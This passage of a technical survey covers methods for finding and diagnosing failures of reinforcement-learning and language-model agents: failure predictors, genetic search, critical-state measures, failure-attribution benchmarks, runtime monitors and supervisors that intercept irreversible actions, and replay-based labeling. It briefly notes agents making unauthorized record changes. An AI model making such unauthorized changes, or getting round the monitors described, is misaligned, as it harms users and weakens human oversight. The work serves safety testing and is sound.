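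During training, one method records each run's starting condition, whether the run failed, and how far the agent's training had progressed. It then trains a network on this information to predict, at the start of a run, the probability that the agent will fail under its policy. To find a failure of the finished agent, the method draws a number of random starting conditions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails.

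The method assumes that weak and strong versions of an agent have trouble with the same situations. Suppose the risk of failure is $g(x)\,h(\theta)$, where $x$ is the starting condition and $\theta$ is the version of the agent. Weak versions then fail often enough for the network to learn $g$. Even if the network badly misjudges $h$ for the finished agent, that error doesn't change which starting conditions rank highest.

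In a driving simulator, where the starting condition was the shape of the track, the search found a collision in a median of 5 runs, compared with 1,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, it found a fall in 33 runs instead of 110,000. For the median agent, the search needed 198 times fewer runs in driving and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. Including the time to train the predictor, it was 27 times faster in driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

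The same predictor can help estimate how often the agent fails. Testing only risky starts would overstate the failure rate, so each result gets a weight that corrects for how often the program chose that kind of start:

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p(X_t)}{q(X_t)}\,C_t$$

Here $p$ is the normal probability of starting condition $X_t$, $q$ is its probability under the chosen sampling, and $C_t$ is 1 if the run failed. Uesato and colleagues prove that the most efficient $q$ is proportional to $p$ times the square root of the true failure probability. Suppose 1% of starts are hard and lead to failure with probability 0.04, while the rest do so with probability 0.0001. Hard starts should then make up about 17% of the tests, and each failure from a hard start should count as 0.06 of a failure.

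With this correction, estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability, took 15,000 runs instead of 510,000. In driving, it took 750 instead of 11,000. These reductions are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because a good estimate has to cover every kind of failure.

### A genetic search for failing runs

In *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022), the group behind SMARLA presented STARLA, which constructs new failing runs from recorded ones. It begins with 1,500 or more random runs of the trained agent and scores each run on three measures:

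- its total reward
- the probability of failure that a random forest predicts from the groups of states in the run
- the average difference between the probabilities of the agent's two most likely actions

The search favors runs with low reward, a high predicted probability of failure or a small difference between the top two actions. It joins the beginning of one run to the end of another at states where the agent has similar Q-values. It also makes small changes to a state, such as to the angle of the pole in CartPole, and lets the agent continue from there. After up to ten generations of such changes, the search executes the most promising runs in the simulator and keeps those that fail.

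With the same number of executed runs, STARLA found an average of 32% more failing runs than random testing in CartPole (2,367 compared with 1,789) and 19% more in Mountain Car (466 compared with 390). When the starting runs also count toward the budget, the gains fall to 25% and 11%. The agents were weak, failing in about a third of random runs in CartPole and an eighth in Mountain Car, so the results don't show how well the search would do when failures are rare.

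The third measure is similar to the scores that explanation methods use. A small difference between the top two actions makes the agent easier to push into a different action. But Zolfagharian and colleagues compared only the complete search with random testing, so the gain can't be attributed to this measure.

When STARLA executes a run it has constructed, the agent may choose a different action from the one in the run. The program then replaces what the agent sees with the recorded state and tries again. Zolfagharian and colleagues justify this by noting that the two states are similar and that real sensors are noisy. But a failure that depends on such a replacement may never occur in normal use, so anyone using STARLA's runs as known failures would be safer keeping only those that fail without one.

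### Backing up from dead ends

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler et al., 2022) describes a way to look for difficult states without using the agent. A search program tries actions in the simulator until it finds a sequence that solves the task, backtracking whenever it reaches an unsafe state. "Boundary states" are states on the successful path where a different action led to an unsafe state.

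They call a state "bad" if every policy is certain to end in a violation from there, which is a stricter version of a dangerous state. A boundary state is one that isn't bad but has at least one action that can lead to a bad state. It roughly corresponds to a critical state, except that the definition depends on whether a bad outcome is possible, not on how probable it is. By this standard, all five of the delivery robot's states are boundary states, including the open floor (A), where either action has a small chance of ending in failure.

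Because outcomes can be random, the search has to repeat each action. It needs $\log(1-c)/\log(1-p)$ repetitions to observe an outcome of probability $p$ at least once with confidence $c$. At 90% confidence, this is 22 repetitions for an outcome with a 10% probability and 230 for one with a 1% probability, such as the robot failing on the open floor.

The test replays the successful path up to a boundary state, lets the agent act for 40 steps and records whether it reaches an unsafe state. In the video game Super Mario Bros., agents with the largest set of actions failed about 38% of these tests, compared with about 10% for agents that could only run and jump to the right. Tests that started slightly before or after a boundary state revealed further failures. At two boundary states, the agent passed the original test but failed from nearby positions.

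Tappler and colleagues' main experiments compare agents and types of test but include no random-testing baseline, so they don't show how much the search improves on random testing. Their boundary states are still useful for testing flags because they don't depend on the agent's value estimates. But the successful path may pass through states the agent would never reach by itself, so a failure there reveals a weakness that may not matter in normal use.

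### What an alarm tells an engineer

A failure predictor estimates the risk under the policy, so even a good one would raise alarms in the skid (C), when it is too late to act. A measure of stakes would flag the junction by the stairs (B) on every delivery. To take control in time, an engineer needs to know both whether failure is likely and whether another action could still prevent it.

An early alarm can also draw attention to the wrong decision. An alarm in the corridor before the repainted junction (F) would leave time for the detour, but the mistake to correct comes later, in D.

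Descriptions of failing runs can have the opposite problem of flagging states too late. Zolfagharian and colleagues trained decision trees on STARLA's results to find rules for when the agent fails. In CartPole, the rules had a median precision of 98.75% and a median recall of 98.90%. One rule describes a cart near the right edge of the track with its pole leaning sharply to the right. The agent has to push right to save the pole, which sends the cart off the track. The rule is accurate, but the run is probably lost by the time it applies, so the decisions worth examining are the earlier ones that brought the cart there.

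Some recent monitors estimate the risk before the agent acts. *ReAP* (2026) first trains a detector to recognize failures in a robot's camera images. A second model then predicts how a proposed action will change the detector's representation of the scene, and the detector scores this prediction. If such a monitor scored every available action accurately, it would give turning right in D a risk of 0.80 and turning left 0.05. The difference between these risks is the stakes, so one monitor would supply both the risk and the stakes. It would have to learn the effects of actions the robot seldom takes.

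Other monitors learn a model of how the agent moves between groups of states. *ProbGuard* (2025) does this for language-model agents, grouping states by the conditions in a safety rule. From the current group, it calculates the probability that the agent will keep to the rule and intervenes if this falls below a threshold. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) reports that monitors with a learned model were more accurate than the alternatives, especially those without a model. SMARLA doesn't use such a model, which is a reason to include both types in any comparison.

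Zolfagharian and colleagues didn't compare SMARLA with an importance score or another monitor, so their results don't show whether a Q-gap or a learned mask would have flagged any of the 19 collisions that SMARLA missed.

### Failures of a new kind

A predictor trained on failures can miss kinds of failure that are absent from its training data. If a run reaches a state whose Q-values fit none of the known groups, SMARLA ignores that state and continues with the others. This worked in its experiments, where there were few such states. But when an agent reaches the first repainted junction in a building, the unfamiliar state could be the only warning. Zolfagharian and colleagues mention stopping the run as the more cautious option.

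Monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs don't need examples of failure. Zolfagharian and colleagues describe one for self-driving cars that learns to reconstruct normal camera images and treats a poor reconstruction as a warning. It identified 77% of safety violations up to six seconds in advance. SAFE, a 2025 method described in *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), instead learns from failures using a robot model's internal representations. Those representations might distinguish two junctions with the same Q-values, but only if they encode the difference.

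Learning from weaker agents has a similar limit, because a finished agent may fail in ways its predecessors didn't. Uesato and colleagues also tried restarting the finished agent from every start that had led to a failure in training. This found no failures for one humanoid agent, which had learned to handle all of those starts but could still fall from others. To reduce the risk of missing such failures, they used a predictor for the humanoid that gave higher risks to starts unlike those the predictor was trained on. They also suggested running random tests alongside the search, which at worst doubles the amount of testing needed with random tests alone.

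A search is also less useful if it keeps finding the same failure. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, changed the search tool INDAGO to look for failures that are both likely and different from one another. The new version found up to 83% more unique failures with a self-driving car and up to 40% more with a parking agent. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) argues that reward is a poor guide for testing well-trained agents, since it stays high almost everywhere. Its method instead uses people's knowledge of what makes a task difficult. It took less than half the effort of random testing and found more varied cases.

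A test of a flag shows less when the known failures are all similar. If 500 recorded crashes all happen at repainted junctions, a flag that recognizes only those junctions has a recall of 1. *DreamTest* (2026) evaluates its failure predictor more strictly. It tests predictions on familiar and unfamiliar configurations, and groups similar failing runs to count distinct kinds of failure. The equivalent for the robot would be to train the predictor without any failures at repainted junctions, then check whether it still raises an alarm at D.

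## Finding the step that decided a language-model agent's task

Most of the agents discussed so far choose from a short list of moves or a range of steering angles. Researchers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models that work on a task over many turns and call tools such as a search engine. Finding the step that decided such a task is harder because both the states and the actions are text.

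The state is everything the model has read and written so far: its instructions, its earlier messages and the results of its tool calls. Almost every state is new, so counts for individual states, like those from mutant runs, would stay near zero. An action might be a search query or a request to refund an order, and there are too many possible actions to list them all and find the best and the worst. The worst is usually nonsense that the agent would never write, so the difference in value between the best and worst actions would be large at almost any step where a bad message could ruin the task.

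Replaying a step is also difficult, because every continuation requires many more calls to a large model and some actions, such as sending an e-mail, can't be undone. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) adds that complete reruns are hard to interpret, since later steps may differ for reasons unrelated to the change being tested.

### Sampling the agent's own alternatives

*CARL* gets around the endless list of actions by considering only those the agent might itself have taken. At a given state, the agent draws several alternative actions. After each one it finishes the task by always choosing the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). The criticality of the state is the standard deviation of the resulting rewards:

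$$C(s) = \mathrm{std}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot|s)}\big[R(\tau_{s,a'})\big]$$

Here $\tau_{s,a'}$ is the run that follows action $a'$. Because the agent makes no random choices later in the run, differences in reward come from the sampled action.

The measurements covered 294 states from 70 questions that an agent answered by searching and reading web pages. In over half of the states, changing the action had almost no effect on the reward. In about 10%, the standard deviation of the reward across sampled actions was above 0.4. If the reward is either 0 or 1, this means between 20% and 80% of those actions led to a correct answer. Choosing a search query or a page to open mattered more than summarizing a page or writing the answer, and the first few states generally mattered more than later ones.

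The delivery robot example shows how this measure differs from stakes. Suppose the robot picks its actions at random, using the probabilities from the earlier entropy calculation. It turns right 62% of the time at the repainted junction (D). The table gives the standard deviation of the true success probabilities over the robot's choices.

| State | True stakes | Criticality | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
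| A, open floor | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.998 |
| B, junction by stairs | 0.88 | 0.011 | 0.002 |
| C, skidding | 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.984 |
| D, repainted junction | 0.75 | 0.364 | 0.956 |
| E, closing door | 0.67 | 0.023 | 0.014 |

D scores high because the robot's choice there matters and often varies. The junction by the stairs (B) has the highest stakes but scores close to zero because the robot almost never turns right there. The measure would also miss a confident mistake. If the robot had estimated 0.10 for left and 0.95 for right in D, D's criticality would be only about 0.01.

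### Why high entropy serves as a proxy

Measuring criticality takes many rollouts, so *CARL* uses the entropy of the agent's actions instead, on the grounds that an agent with several plausible options spreads its probability over them. It draws $N$ actions $Y_1, \dots, Y_N$ and calculates

$$H(s) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{|Y_i|}\log \pi(Y_i \mid s)$$

where $|Y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the action. Dividing by the length prevents long actions from scoring higher just because they are long.

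High-criticality states tended to have higher entropy than low-criticality ones ($p = 0.002$, Cliff's delta = 0.42). Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen high-criticality state has higher entropy than a randomly chosen low-criticality one about 71% of the time. Entropy is therefore useful for directing computation, but a reviewer who relied on it would often examine the wrong states.

This result need not conflict with the rule for classical agents that low entropy marks a critical state, because the two use different measures of criticality. The Q-gap gives an action the agent would never take the same weight as the one it prefers. CARL weights each action by the agent's probability of taking it, so a state where the agent nearly always does the same thing gets a low score, however bad the alternatives are. Some of the correlation between entropy and criticality therefore follows from how CARL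 defines criticality.

High entropy can also mean that the options are about equally good, as on the open floor. Language adds another source of error, because a model may have high entropy over how to phrase a search even when every phrasing finds the same pages.

### Training on the critical states

CARL begins with a few complete runs. It then returns to states whose entropy is high relative to the number of actions already tried there, and has the agent continue from a new action. It averages the rewards of the continuations to get each state's expected reward, and credits each action with the change in expected reward it produces. The model learns only from states where it tried at least two actions. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the standard method used for comparison, gives every action in a run the same credit.

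With a four-billion-parameter model and up to 32 actions per run, the average F1 score on seven sets of questions was 59.2, compared with 57.4 for GRPO. The model learned from 32 actions per question instead of 115, but generating the runs took 141 actions instead of 115. With a three-billion-parameter model, the F1 gain was only 0.7 points and the number of actions used for learning hardly changed.

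Further experiments with a limit of ten actions separate the effect of choosing states from that of crediting individual actions. The full method scored 58.4 and GRPO 57.0. Branching from random states instead of high-entropy ones lowered the score to 56.2, so the choice of states helped. Replacing the credit for individual actions with the reward of the whole run lowered it further, to 52.9. Since both affect the score, better training results alone aren't enough to conclude that entropy finds the right states.

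### Separating the action from what follows

A step can be followed by success in some runs and failure in others without having caused the difference. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Critical-State RL*, saw this in a language model working on tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark for tool use. In one type of task, the benchmark withholds a tool that the user's request requires and makes it available on the next turn. The agent should wait on the first turn (the decision turn) and call the tool on the second (the recovery turn). In one group of runs, the agent always correctly waited on the decision turn, but the reward still varied between 0 and 1 because of what it did afterwards.

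To separate the two sources of variation, the method samples eight actions from the model at the same history and runs four continuations after each. It then estimates how much of the variance in reward comes from the choice of action. The variance score for classical agents does the same, but samples actions uniformly at random. With only four continuations per action, the average rewards also differ by luck. If every action succeeds half of the time, for example, the averages still have a variance of $0.25/4 = 0.0625$. The method estimates this error from the variation among continuations of the same action and subtracts it.

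Chen and colleagues use "critical state" for a group of similar histories that meets three conditions:

- A reward measured within a few turns captures everything about the action that affects the final result.
- Some action has a higher expected reward than the average action of a reference policy. They call this headroom.
- The actions that the model itself samples differ in expected reward, so that training has something to reinforce.

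This is narrower than the risk-based definition, which requires only that some actions, but not all, carry too much risk.

The diagnosis was tested by training the model Gemma 4 separately on each turn. In the second type of task in the table, a piece of information doesn't arrive until the next turn, and the typical mistake is to act before then.

| Task and trained turn | Variance due to action | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
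|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tool, recovery | 0.0267 | 14.0% | 28.3% |
| Missing tool, decision | 0.0103 | 14.0% | 9.5% |
| Missing information, decision | 0.0361 | 43.5% | 47.3% |
| Missing information, recovery | 0.0000 | 43.5% | 44.5% |

In both tasks, training helped more on the turn with the higher variance. This is stronger evidence than the CARL experiments provide, because the diagnosis came first and the comparison included the lower-variance turn. But the evidence covers only two choices, each between two turns, and the results for the lower-variance turns come from single training runs. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the size of the variance predicts the size of the gain.

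Finding the right turn also doesn't determine how to correct it. When the model was trained to imitate fixed correct answers on the recovery turn, its accuracy stayed at least six points below where it started, because it began calling tools when it should have declined.

### Advice written after the run

Another way to find important steps uses a model's comments on a finished run without taking them as the answer. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) has a second model, the reflector, read one state and everything that happened afterwards, and write advice for that state. The agent then receives the advice in its prompt. If an action has probability $p_0$ without the advice and $p_1$ with it, its estimated advantage is

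$$\hat{A} = \beta \ln \frac{Z\,p_1}{p_0}$$

where $\beta$ sets the scale and $Z$, which is the same for every action in the state, makes the probabilities add up to 1. An action that becomes more probable with the advice gets a higher estimate. The paper proves that some reward function always exists for which this formula is correct. The proof would hold for bad advice too, so only experiments can show whether the estimates fit the real task.

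The main test used a corridor of ten cells, with a key at the left end and a locked door at the right. The corridor is simple enough that the true advantages can be calculated. The method estimated these advantages about as accurately from 10 runs as averaging the returns did from 1,000.

The researchers then scored each state by how much the agent's action probabilities would have to change to improve its performance. The true scores peaked when the agent picked up the key and at an earlier state where it should have headed for the key but often didn't. The advice-based scores showed both peaks. When the researchers instead gave a model 1,000 runs and asked it to name the critical state in each, it identified only the key pickup. They attribute the earlier state's importance to this particular agent's weakness there, which the model overlooked even though its input included information about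 the agent's policy.

For the delivery robot, this kind of score would be high at the repainted junction and low at the junction by the stairs, where the robot already acts well. The score is therefore more useful than stakes for finding mistakes. However, it has been shown to work only in a toy corridor with four possible actions, and calculating it means going through every possible action, so the list of actions must be short.

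### Failures labeled by people

None of these three methods was tested on a collection of real failures with known causes. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced such a collection, Who&When, with 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. The tasks are real-world questions, many of which require browsing the web.

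Under their causal definition, a mistaken action is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct one, while keeping the earlier steps and adjusting the later ones so that they are correct too, would make the run succeed. If several errors meet this test, the earliest is the decisive one.

Zhang and colleagues' definition can pick a different decisive step from the one found by replaying the run with the same agent. If the delivery robot fails after going through the corridor (F) to the repainted junction (D), a replay would mark F, because taking the detour there usually saves the delivery, while their definition marks D.

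Three experts applied the definition by reading the logs and, where necessary, visiting the websites the agents had used, so their labels are judgments about what would have happened rather than measurements. Each labeled a third of the runs with the responsible agent, the decisive step and a reason, and marked any label they were unsure of. They discussed the uncertain labels until they agreed, then checked one another's work. This took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per run, and the experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

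Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the same answers in three ways: by reading the whole log at once, by reading one step at a time until it found a mistake, or by repeatedly choosing the half of the log that contained the mistake. Reading the whole log was the most accurate way to identify the responsible agent (53.5%), and reading step by step was the most accurate way to find the exact step (14.2%). Both figures are averages over two kinds of system and over tests with and without the correct answer to the question. Random guessing would average about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step, so even the best method for finding the step was barely better than chance.

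Accuracy fell as logs got longer, and all three methods were close to 0% accurate at identifying the exact step in runs of 93 to 130 steps. They were better at finding patterns across many runs. In the largest group of logs from a single system, all three correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures.

### Results from 2026

In *DeFA* (2026), the step-by-step method found the exact step in 22% to 27% of the Who&When runs, depending on which of three models it used, and came within three steps in about 60%. The older figure of 14.2% is not directly comparable because it gives extra weight to a system with long logs. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) also found that every model it tested had weak step accuracy and that larger models were not consistently better.

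High accuracy on labeled data can be misleading. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined failed runs of small agents on airline and retail tasks. Always naming the last step was correct 88% of the time on the airline tasks and 96% on the retail tasks. In 14 of the 34 failed airline runs, there was only one step to choose from. A diagnosis should therefore be compared with simple position rules as well as random guessing.

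Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark described in *ReCast* (2026), relies less on judgment. Its creators inserted an error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed, which gave them 12,326 failures with a known cause. The inserted errors may still differ from those that agents make on their own.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, test a diagnosis without labels, by checking whether changing the chosen step makes the run succeed. Their agents handle refunds, product recalls and damage reports for a simulated online retailer. A second model reads a failed run, picks one step and proposes a different action. The simulator restores the exact state before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue from there in five separate runs. From the success rate of these runs, they subtract the success rate when the agent repeats its original action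 at the same step, since it might have recovered anyway.

On 62 failures that averaged 66 steps, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 points, but its lead over the other models was not statistically significant. There were five failures that no model repaired. When Canale and Soulis forced one strong model to intervene at the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points, so the rule that worked on the airline and retail labels did not work here.

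These scores can't be compared with accuracy on Who&When. The decisive step is supposed to be the earliest cause of the failure, but Canale and Soulis note that a successful repair can occur later. For example, a correction can rescue a run some time after the original mistake by making the agent open a document it had missed.

### Trained agents and prompted agents

The evidence about critical states and the evidence about failures come mostly from different agents. CARL trained its search agents with reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues also trained their tool-using models this way, but they made the diagnosis before that training. The agent in the corridor was an existing model given a prompt, though the same paper also trained agents from rewards in small grid worlds.

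The systems in Who&When were teams of existing models with prompts and tools, and Canale and Soulis likewise ran existing small models in their simulator. In this research, reinforcement learning is used mainly to train the models that diagnose failures. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes AgenTracer, a model trained with reinforcement learning on 2,500 labeled failures to identify the decisive step. Whether the results for prompted agents carry over to trained ones remains untested. Training can make an agent repeat the same mistake with little variation, and methods that sample the agent's own alternatives would then have nothing to compare.

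### Steps that teach and steps that do harm

A step can be useful for training without being dangerous. For example, a bad search query may cause an agent to answer a trivia question incorrectly, but the wrong answer hurts nobody.

On the decision turn of the missing-tool tasks, Gemma already avoided changing any records about 97% of the time. Chen and colleagues concluded that this left little room for improvement and trained the recovery turn instead. That was the right choice for raising the average score, but someone concerned with safety would want to check the other 3% for unauthorized changes.

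Harm can also happen well after the step that made it likely. An agent might read an outdated refund policy at step 10 and pay out the wrong amount at step 50. An engineer fixing the agent needs to find step 10, but a supervisor can still intervene at step 50 to protect the customer's account.

Canale and Soulis separately tested whether a model can prevent a failure during a run. A supervising model watched each run without knowing whether it would fail, and could replace one irreversible action, such as a refund or an e-mail, before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at repairing finished runs but the worst of five supervisors, scoring 14.5 points lower on the same runs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model, was one of the two best supervisors. A good explanation of past failures is therefore weak evidence that a model can prevent new ones.

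To flag unsafe steps, Chen and colleagues' sampling method could measure harm instead of task reward. It would also need to include safe alternatives that the agent never proposes, or it would miss the mistakes the agent always makes.

### A model's account of a failure

Many diagnostic tools have a model reason about cause and effect in words. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), for example, prompts the model to identify the one error without which the run could have succeeded. The answer is a prediction about a run that never took place. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses another model to grade such explanations, partly by how well they match people's. A match makes an explanation more plausible, but the model and the people could both be wrong about the cause.

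Good training results also don't show that the feedback was right about individual steps. In one of the grid worlds, agents still learned well from written feedback that was correct only 70% of the time.

An account of a failure usually claims that a certain step caused it and that the agent acted for a certain reason. These claims need separate tests. Changing the action and continuing the run tests the first claim but not the second. *Beyond Skill Evolution* describes a suitable test for the second, which keeps the earlier steps fixed, edits only the text the model sees at the decision, and compares the actions the model then samples. For example, if an agent writes that it paid a refund because of an outdated policy, one can replace the policy in its context and see whether it still pays.

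## Combining the scores and testing the flag on known failures

Stakes, risk and the cause of an action each reveal faults that the other two can miss. A reviewer who measures all three has to decide how to combine them, then test the combined flag on failures found independently.

### Building the flag

A combined flag takes four steps:

1. Estimate the stakes. From each candidate state, run the agent to the end many times after each available action. The best success rate minus the worst is the estimate.
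2. Estimate the risk under the policy. The runs that began with the agent's own action already provide this, because their failure rate is the risk.
3. Check the cause. In each high-stakes state, change one feature of the world at a time, as in the earlier check of the junctions and the door, and record whether a misleading feature causes the agent's action.
4. Set the cut-offs so that the number of flags fits the alarm budget.

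The table applies these steps to the robot, using the true probabilities and a cut-off of 0.5 for both stakes and risk.

| State | High stakes | High risk | Misleading cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, open floor | no | no | not checked | nothing |
| B, junction by stairs | yes | no | yes | correct the cause before a marking changes |
| C, skidding | no | yes | not checked | limit the damage, then look for an earlier mistake |
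| D, repainted junction | yes | yes | yes | override the robot now and correct the cause |
| E, closing door | yes | no | no | keep as a test for later versions |

High stakes flag B, D and E, and high risk flags C and D. Combining high stakes with a misleading cause flags B and D. Another robot could show high stakes and high risk without a misleading cause. A faulty motor or a missing sensor would produce this pattern, so an engineer should check the hardware and the robot's inputs before retraining the policy.

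When every run ends in success or failure, a state that passes both cut-offs of 0.5 always contains a mistake by the agent. Stakes above 0.5 mean that the best action succeeds with a probability above 0.5, and a risk above 0.5 means that the agent's own action succeeds with a probability below 0.5. The same argument works for any two cut-offs that add up to at least 1, but it fails for cut-offs with a lower sum. Suppose both are 0.3 and a state has two actions with success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2. An agent that takes the better action still has stakes of 0.4 and a risk of 0.4, so the state is flagged even though the agent couldn't have done better.

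Estimated stakes are also biased upward, and the bias grows with the number of actions. If ten actions all succeed half the time and each gets 100 runs, the best observed rate will exceed the worst by about 0.15 on average. Repeating the runs for the apparent best and worst actions, with new random numbers, removes this bias.

The main obstacle is the number of runs. With two actions and 100 runs for each, scoring 200,000 states takes 40 million runs, whereas scoring 2,000 takes 400,000. The candidate states therefore have to be chosen using a score that is quick to compute. The robot's own Q-gap is not enough by itself, because it misses D. It is safer to combine states from several sources, such as those with the largest Q-gaps, the lowest estimated values and the largest disagreements with a second critic, plus some chosen at random.

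### Requiring all signals, accepting any, or multiplying

Requiring all three signals flags only D. Accepting any one signal flags B, C, D and E, every state except the open floor. Requiring at least two signals flags B and D, the most useful list for someone repairing the robot. The skid (C) should trigger a separate alarm for whoever has to deal with the robot when it falls.

Errors also affect the rules differently. Suppose each signal catches 90% of the faults and wrongly marks 5% of the harmless states, and the errors are independent. The next table shows the results with 200,000 harmless states.

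| Rule | Faults caught | Harmless states flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 73% | 25 |
| At least two | 97% | 1,450 |
| Any signal | 99.9% | 28,525 |

If every signal must agree, one wrong signal can block a correct flag, while accepting any signal lets in the false alarms of all of them. Requiring two looks like a good compromise, but these figures depend heavily on the signals failing independently, and signals that come from one critic will often fail together. In D, the robot's own values give stakes of 0.05 and a risk of 0.35. Both are below 0.5, and because the stakes are low, nobody checks the cause. Even the rule that accepts any signal would then miss D, though it would flag D if the risk were measured with rollouts.

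Multiplying the scores removes the need for a separate cut-off for each one. With the true probabilities, stakes times risk is 0.60 in D, 0.026 in C, 0.020 in E, 0.018 in B and 0.0001 in A. D is far ahead, but B ranks below the skid because a low risk reduces the product even when the stakes are high. If the robot supplies both scores, the product in D falls to 0.0175 and D drops to fourth place. If the robot supplies only the stakes and rollouts supply the risk, the product in D is 0.04. D then stays first despite the inaccurate stakes score, because the risk score is accurate and the other states' products are small.

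An estimated score of zero is worse than other inaccurate scores because it makes the whole product zero. At the junction by the stairs, where the risk is 0.02, a set of 20 runs will show no failures about two thirds of the time, giving an estimated risk of zero. Adding a small constant to each score prevents a zero product, but the choice of constant affects the ranking. The product also doesn't show which pattern caused the flag. The reviewer needs to know this because pattern B requires a repair and pattern C requires a search through the earlier steps.

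### What researchers have tested

Two dedicated literature searches found no study that combines stakes, risk and a causal check in one flag and tests it on independently established failures. The closest method is Gajcin and Dusparic's ReCCoVER, which checks critical states for misleading features, but it includes no measure of risk and they tested it only on planted features. Wang and colleagues list benchmarks for their causal importance scores as future work.

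The closest test of an alarm budget on real failures uses only one score. Grushin and colleagues tested two Beamrider agents trained with different algorithms. A 5% budget covered 47% of losses for the first agent but only 22% for the second. The same budget can therefore work much less well for another agent, though 22% is still about four times better than chance.

Grushin and colleagues also recognize that their "true criticality" is low when the agent's own action is the mistake, since random actions then do little harm. They argue that the quickly computed score will usually stay high, because the agent learned it in similar situations where the same action was good. The safety margins fit this explanation. If losing one point of reward was tolerable, one agent could take an average of 2.5 random actions just before it died, compared with 9.2 over the whole game.

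Instead of combining formulas, Du and Driggs-Campbell propose learning from human observers which driving states are critical, so that the definition also reflects the surrounding traffic. Such labels could add a fourth signal, but they could not also be used to test the flag, because it would then score highly just for copying the observers.

### Reproducing a failure before labeling it

Known failures for testing the flag can come from recorded crashes, searches for failures, or complete lists of failures derived from a model of the environment. For recorded runs, the best way to find the decisive step is to restore earlier states and try other actions, but this works only if the replay matches the original run.

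Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed all 71 failed runs from a set recorded in AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps in which language-model agents do tasks by writing code. They reran the recorded code unchanged and counted a replay as faithful only if the printed outputs, database changes and test results all matched, twice. With the settings reconstructed from the records, 42 runs passed. When they also reset the random number generator before every step, 68 passed.

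Most of this gap came from details in the printed text. In 25 runs, the replay stopped because a login token had a different expiry time. When only the databases and test results were compared, 66 runs passed with the original settings and 70 with the resets. This looser comparison may be enough for a replay of fixed actions, but in a labeling test the agent continues by itself after the changed action and could react to the different text.

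Discarding the runs that don't reproduce would also distort the test, because it would leave mainly short and simple failures. With the original settings, all 41 runs with at most one login request reproduced, but only one of the 30 with more did. Among runs of at least 20 steps, 4 of 24 reproduced.

A replay that passes every check can still differ in ways that matter later. In one AppWorld run, both kinds of replay produced matching outputs, databases and test results. Liu and Lu then added a short program that logged out and tried to use an earlier login token. The program succeeded in only one replay because the token was no longer valid in the other. A substitute action that used the token would have received a different label in each replay.

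### Finding the decisive step by replay

Once a failure reproduces, labeling it takes four steps:

1. Restore the state before each step, let the agent repeat its original action, and run it to the end several times. This gives the success rate without any correction.
2. Restore the same state and do the same with each of several other actions.
3. Find the earliest step at which another action raises the success rate by an amount chosen in advance.
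4. Repeat the comparison at that step with new random numbers, and keep the label only if the difference remains.

Canale and Soulis use the repeated original action as a "placebo" when scoring diagnoses. Their work also shows that clean labels can require discarding many failures. Their agents produced 124 failures, of which 78 occurred in at least two of three attempts at the same task. Of these, they kept the 62 in which the agent, after repeating its own action at an early checkpoint, recovered no more than 20% of the time; the average recovery rate was 3.5%. This selection makes the labels more reliable but leaves out intermittent failures, which can be just as dangerous. A test should report those separately, with a probability instead of a single decisive step.

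Without the last step of the procedure, chance alone can produce a label. Suppose a run has 50 steps, the tester tries three other actions at each, and none of them helps. If the agent recovers by luck 3.5% of the time, there is a 16% chance that at least one of five continuations succeeds. If one success were enough, about 25 of the 150 actions would appear to repair the run, probably including one near the beginning. Requiring four successes out of five nearly eliminates the problem at this recovery rate, but at a rate of 20% it would still leave about one false repair per run.

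*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses the more permissive rule. A language model proposes three corrections for each step of a failed run, and the step is held responsible if any of them leads to success. This score has no placebo. For programming tasks, success was confirmed by running the corrected code. For arithmetic, web questions and medical browsing, a model predicted the outcome. Those predicted labels are weaker evidence, and a flag tested on them might only learn to match another model's predictions.

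Some failures have no single decisive step. CausalFlow found a repair that passed its own validation for 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 43%. The remaining failures may have needed several changes, or a correction that the model didn't generate. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for improving customer-service agents, recommends replaying failed runs while varying the model, its instructions and its tools separately, and labeling a failure "multi-cause or unknown" if the replays don't isolate the cause. Including such runs in the test would penalize the flag for missing a step that may not exist.

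The reviewer must also decide beforehand how close a flag has to be to the decisive step to count as a hit. For example, a replay may label the corridor (F) as the decisive step, but a flag at the repainted junction (D) would still help. One could accept any flag between the decisive step and the point at which no action can prevent the failure. But wider windows make chance hits more likely. Flagging 1% of states at random hits a given state 1% of the time, but hits at least one state in a window of ten 9.6% of the time. A flag that hits 75% of such windows therefore does about 8 times better than chance, because the chance rate to compare it with is 9.6% rather than 1%.

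### Planted faults

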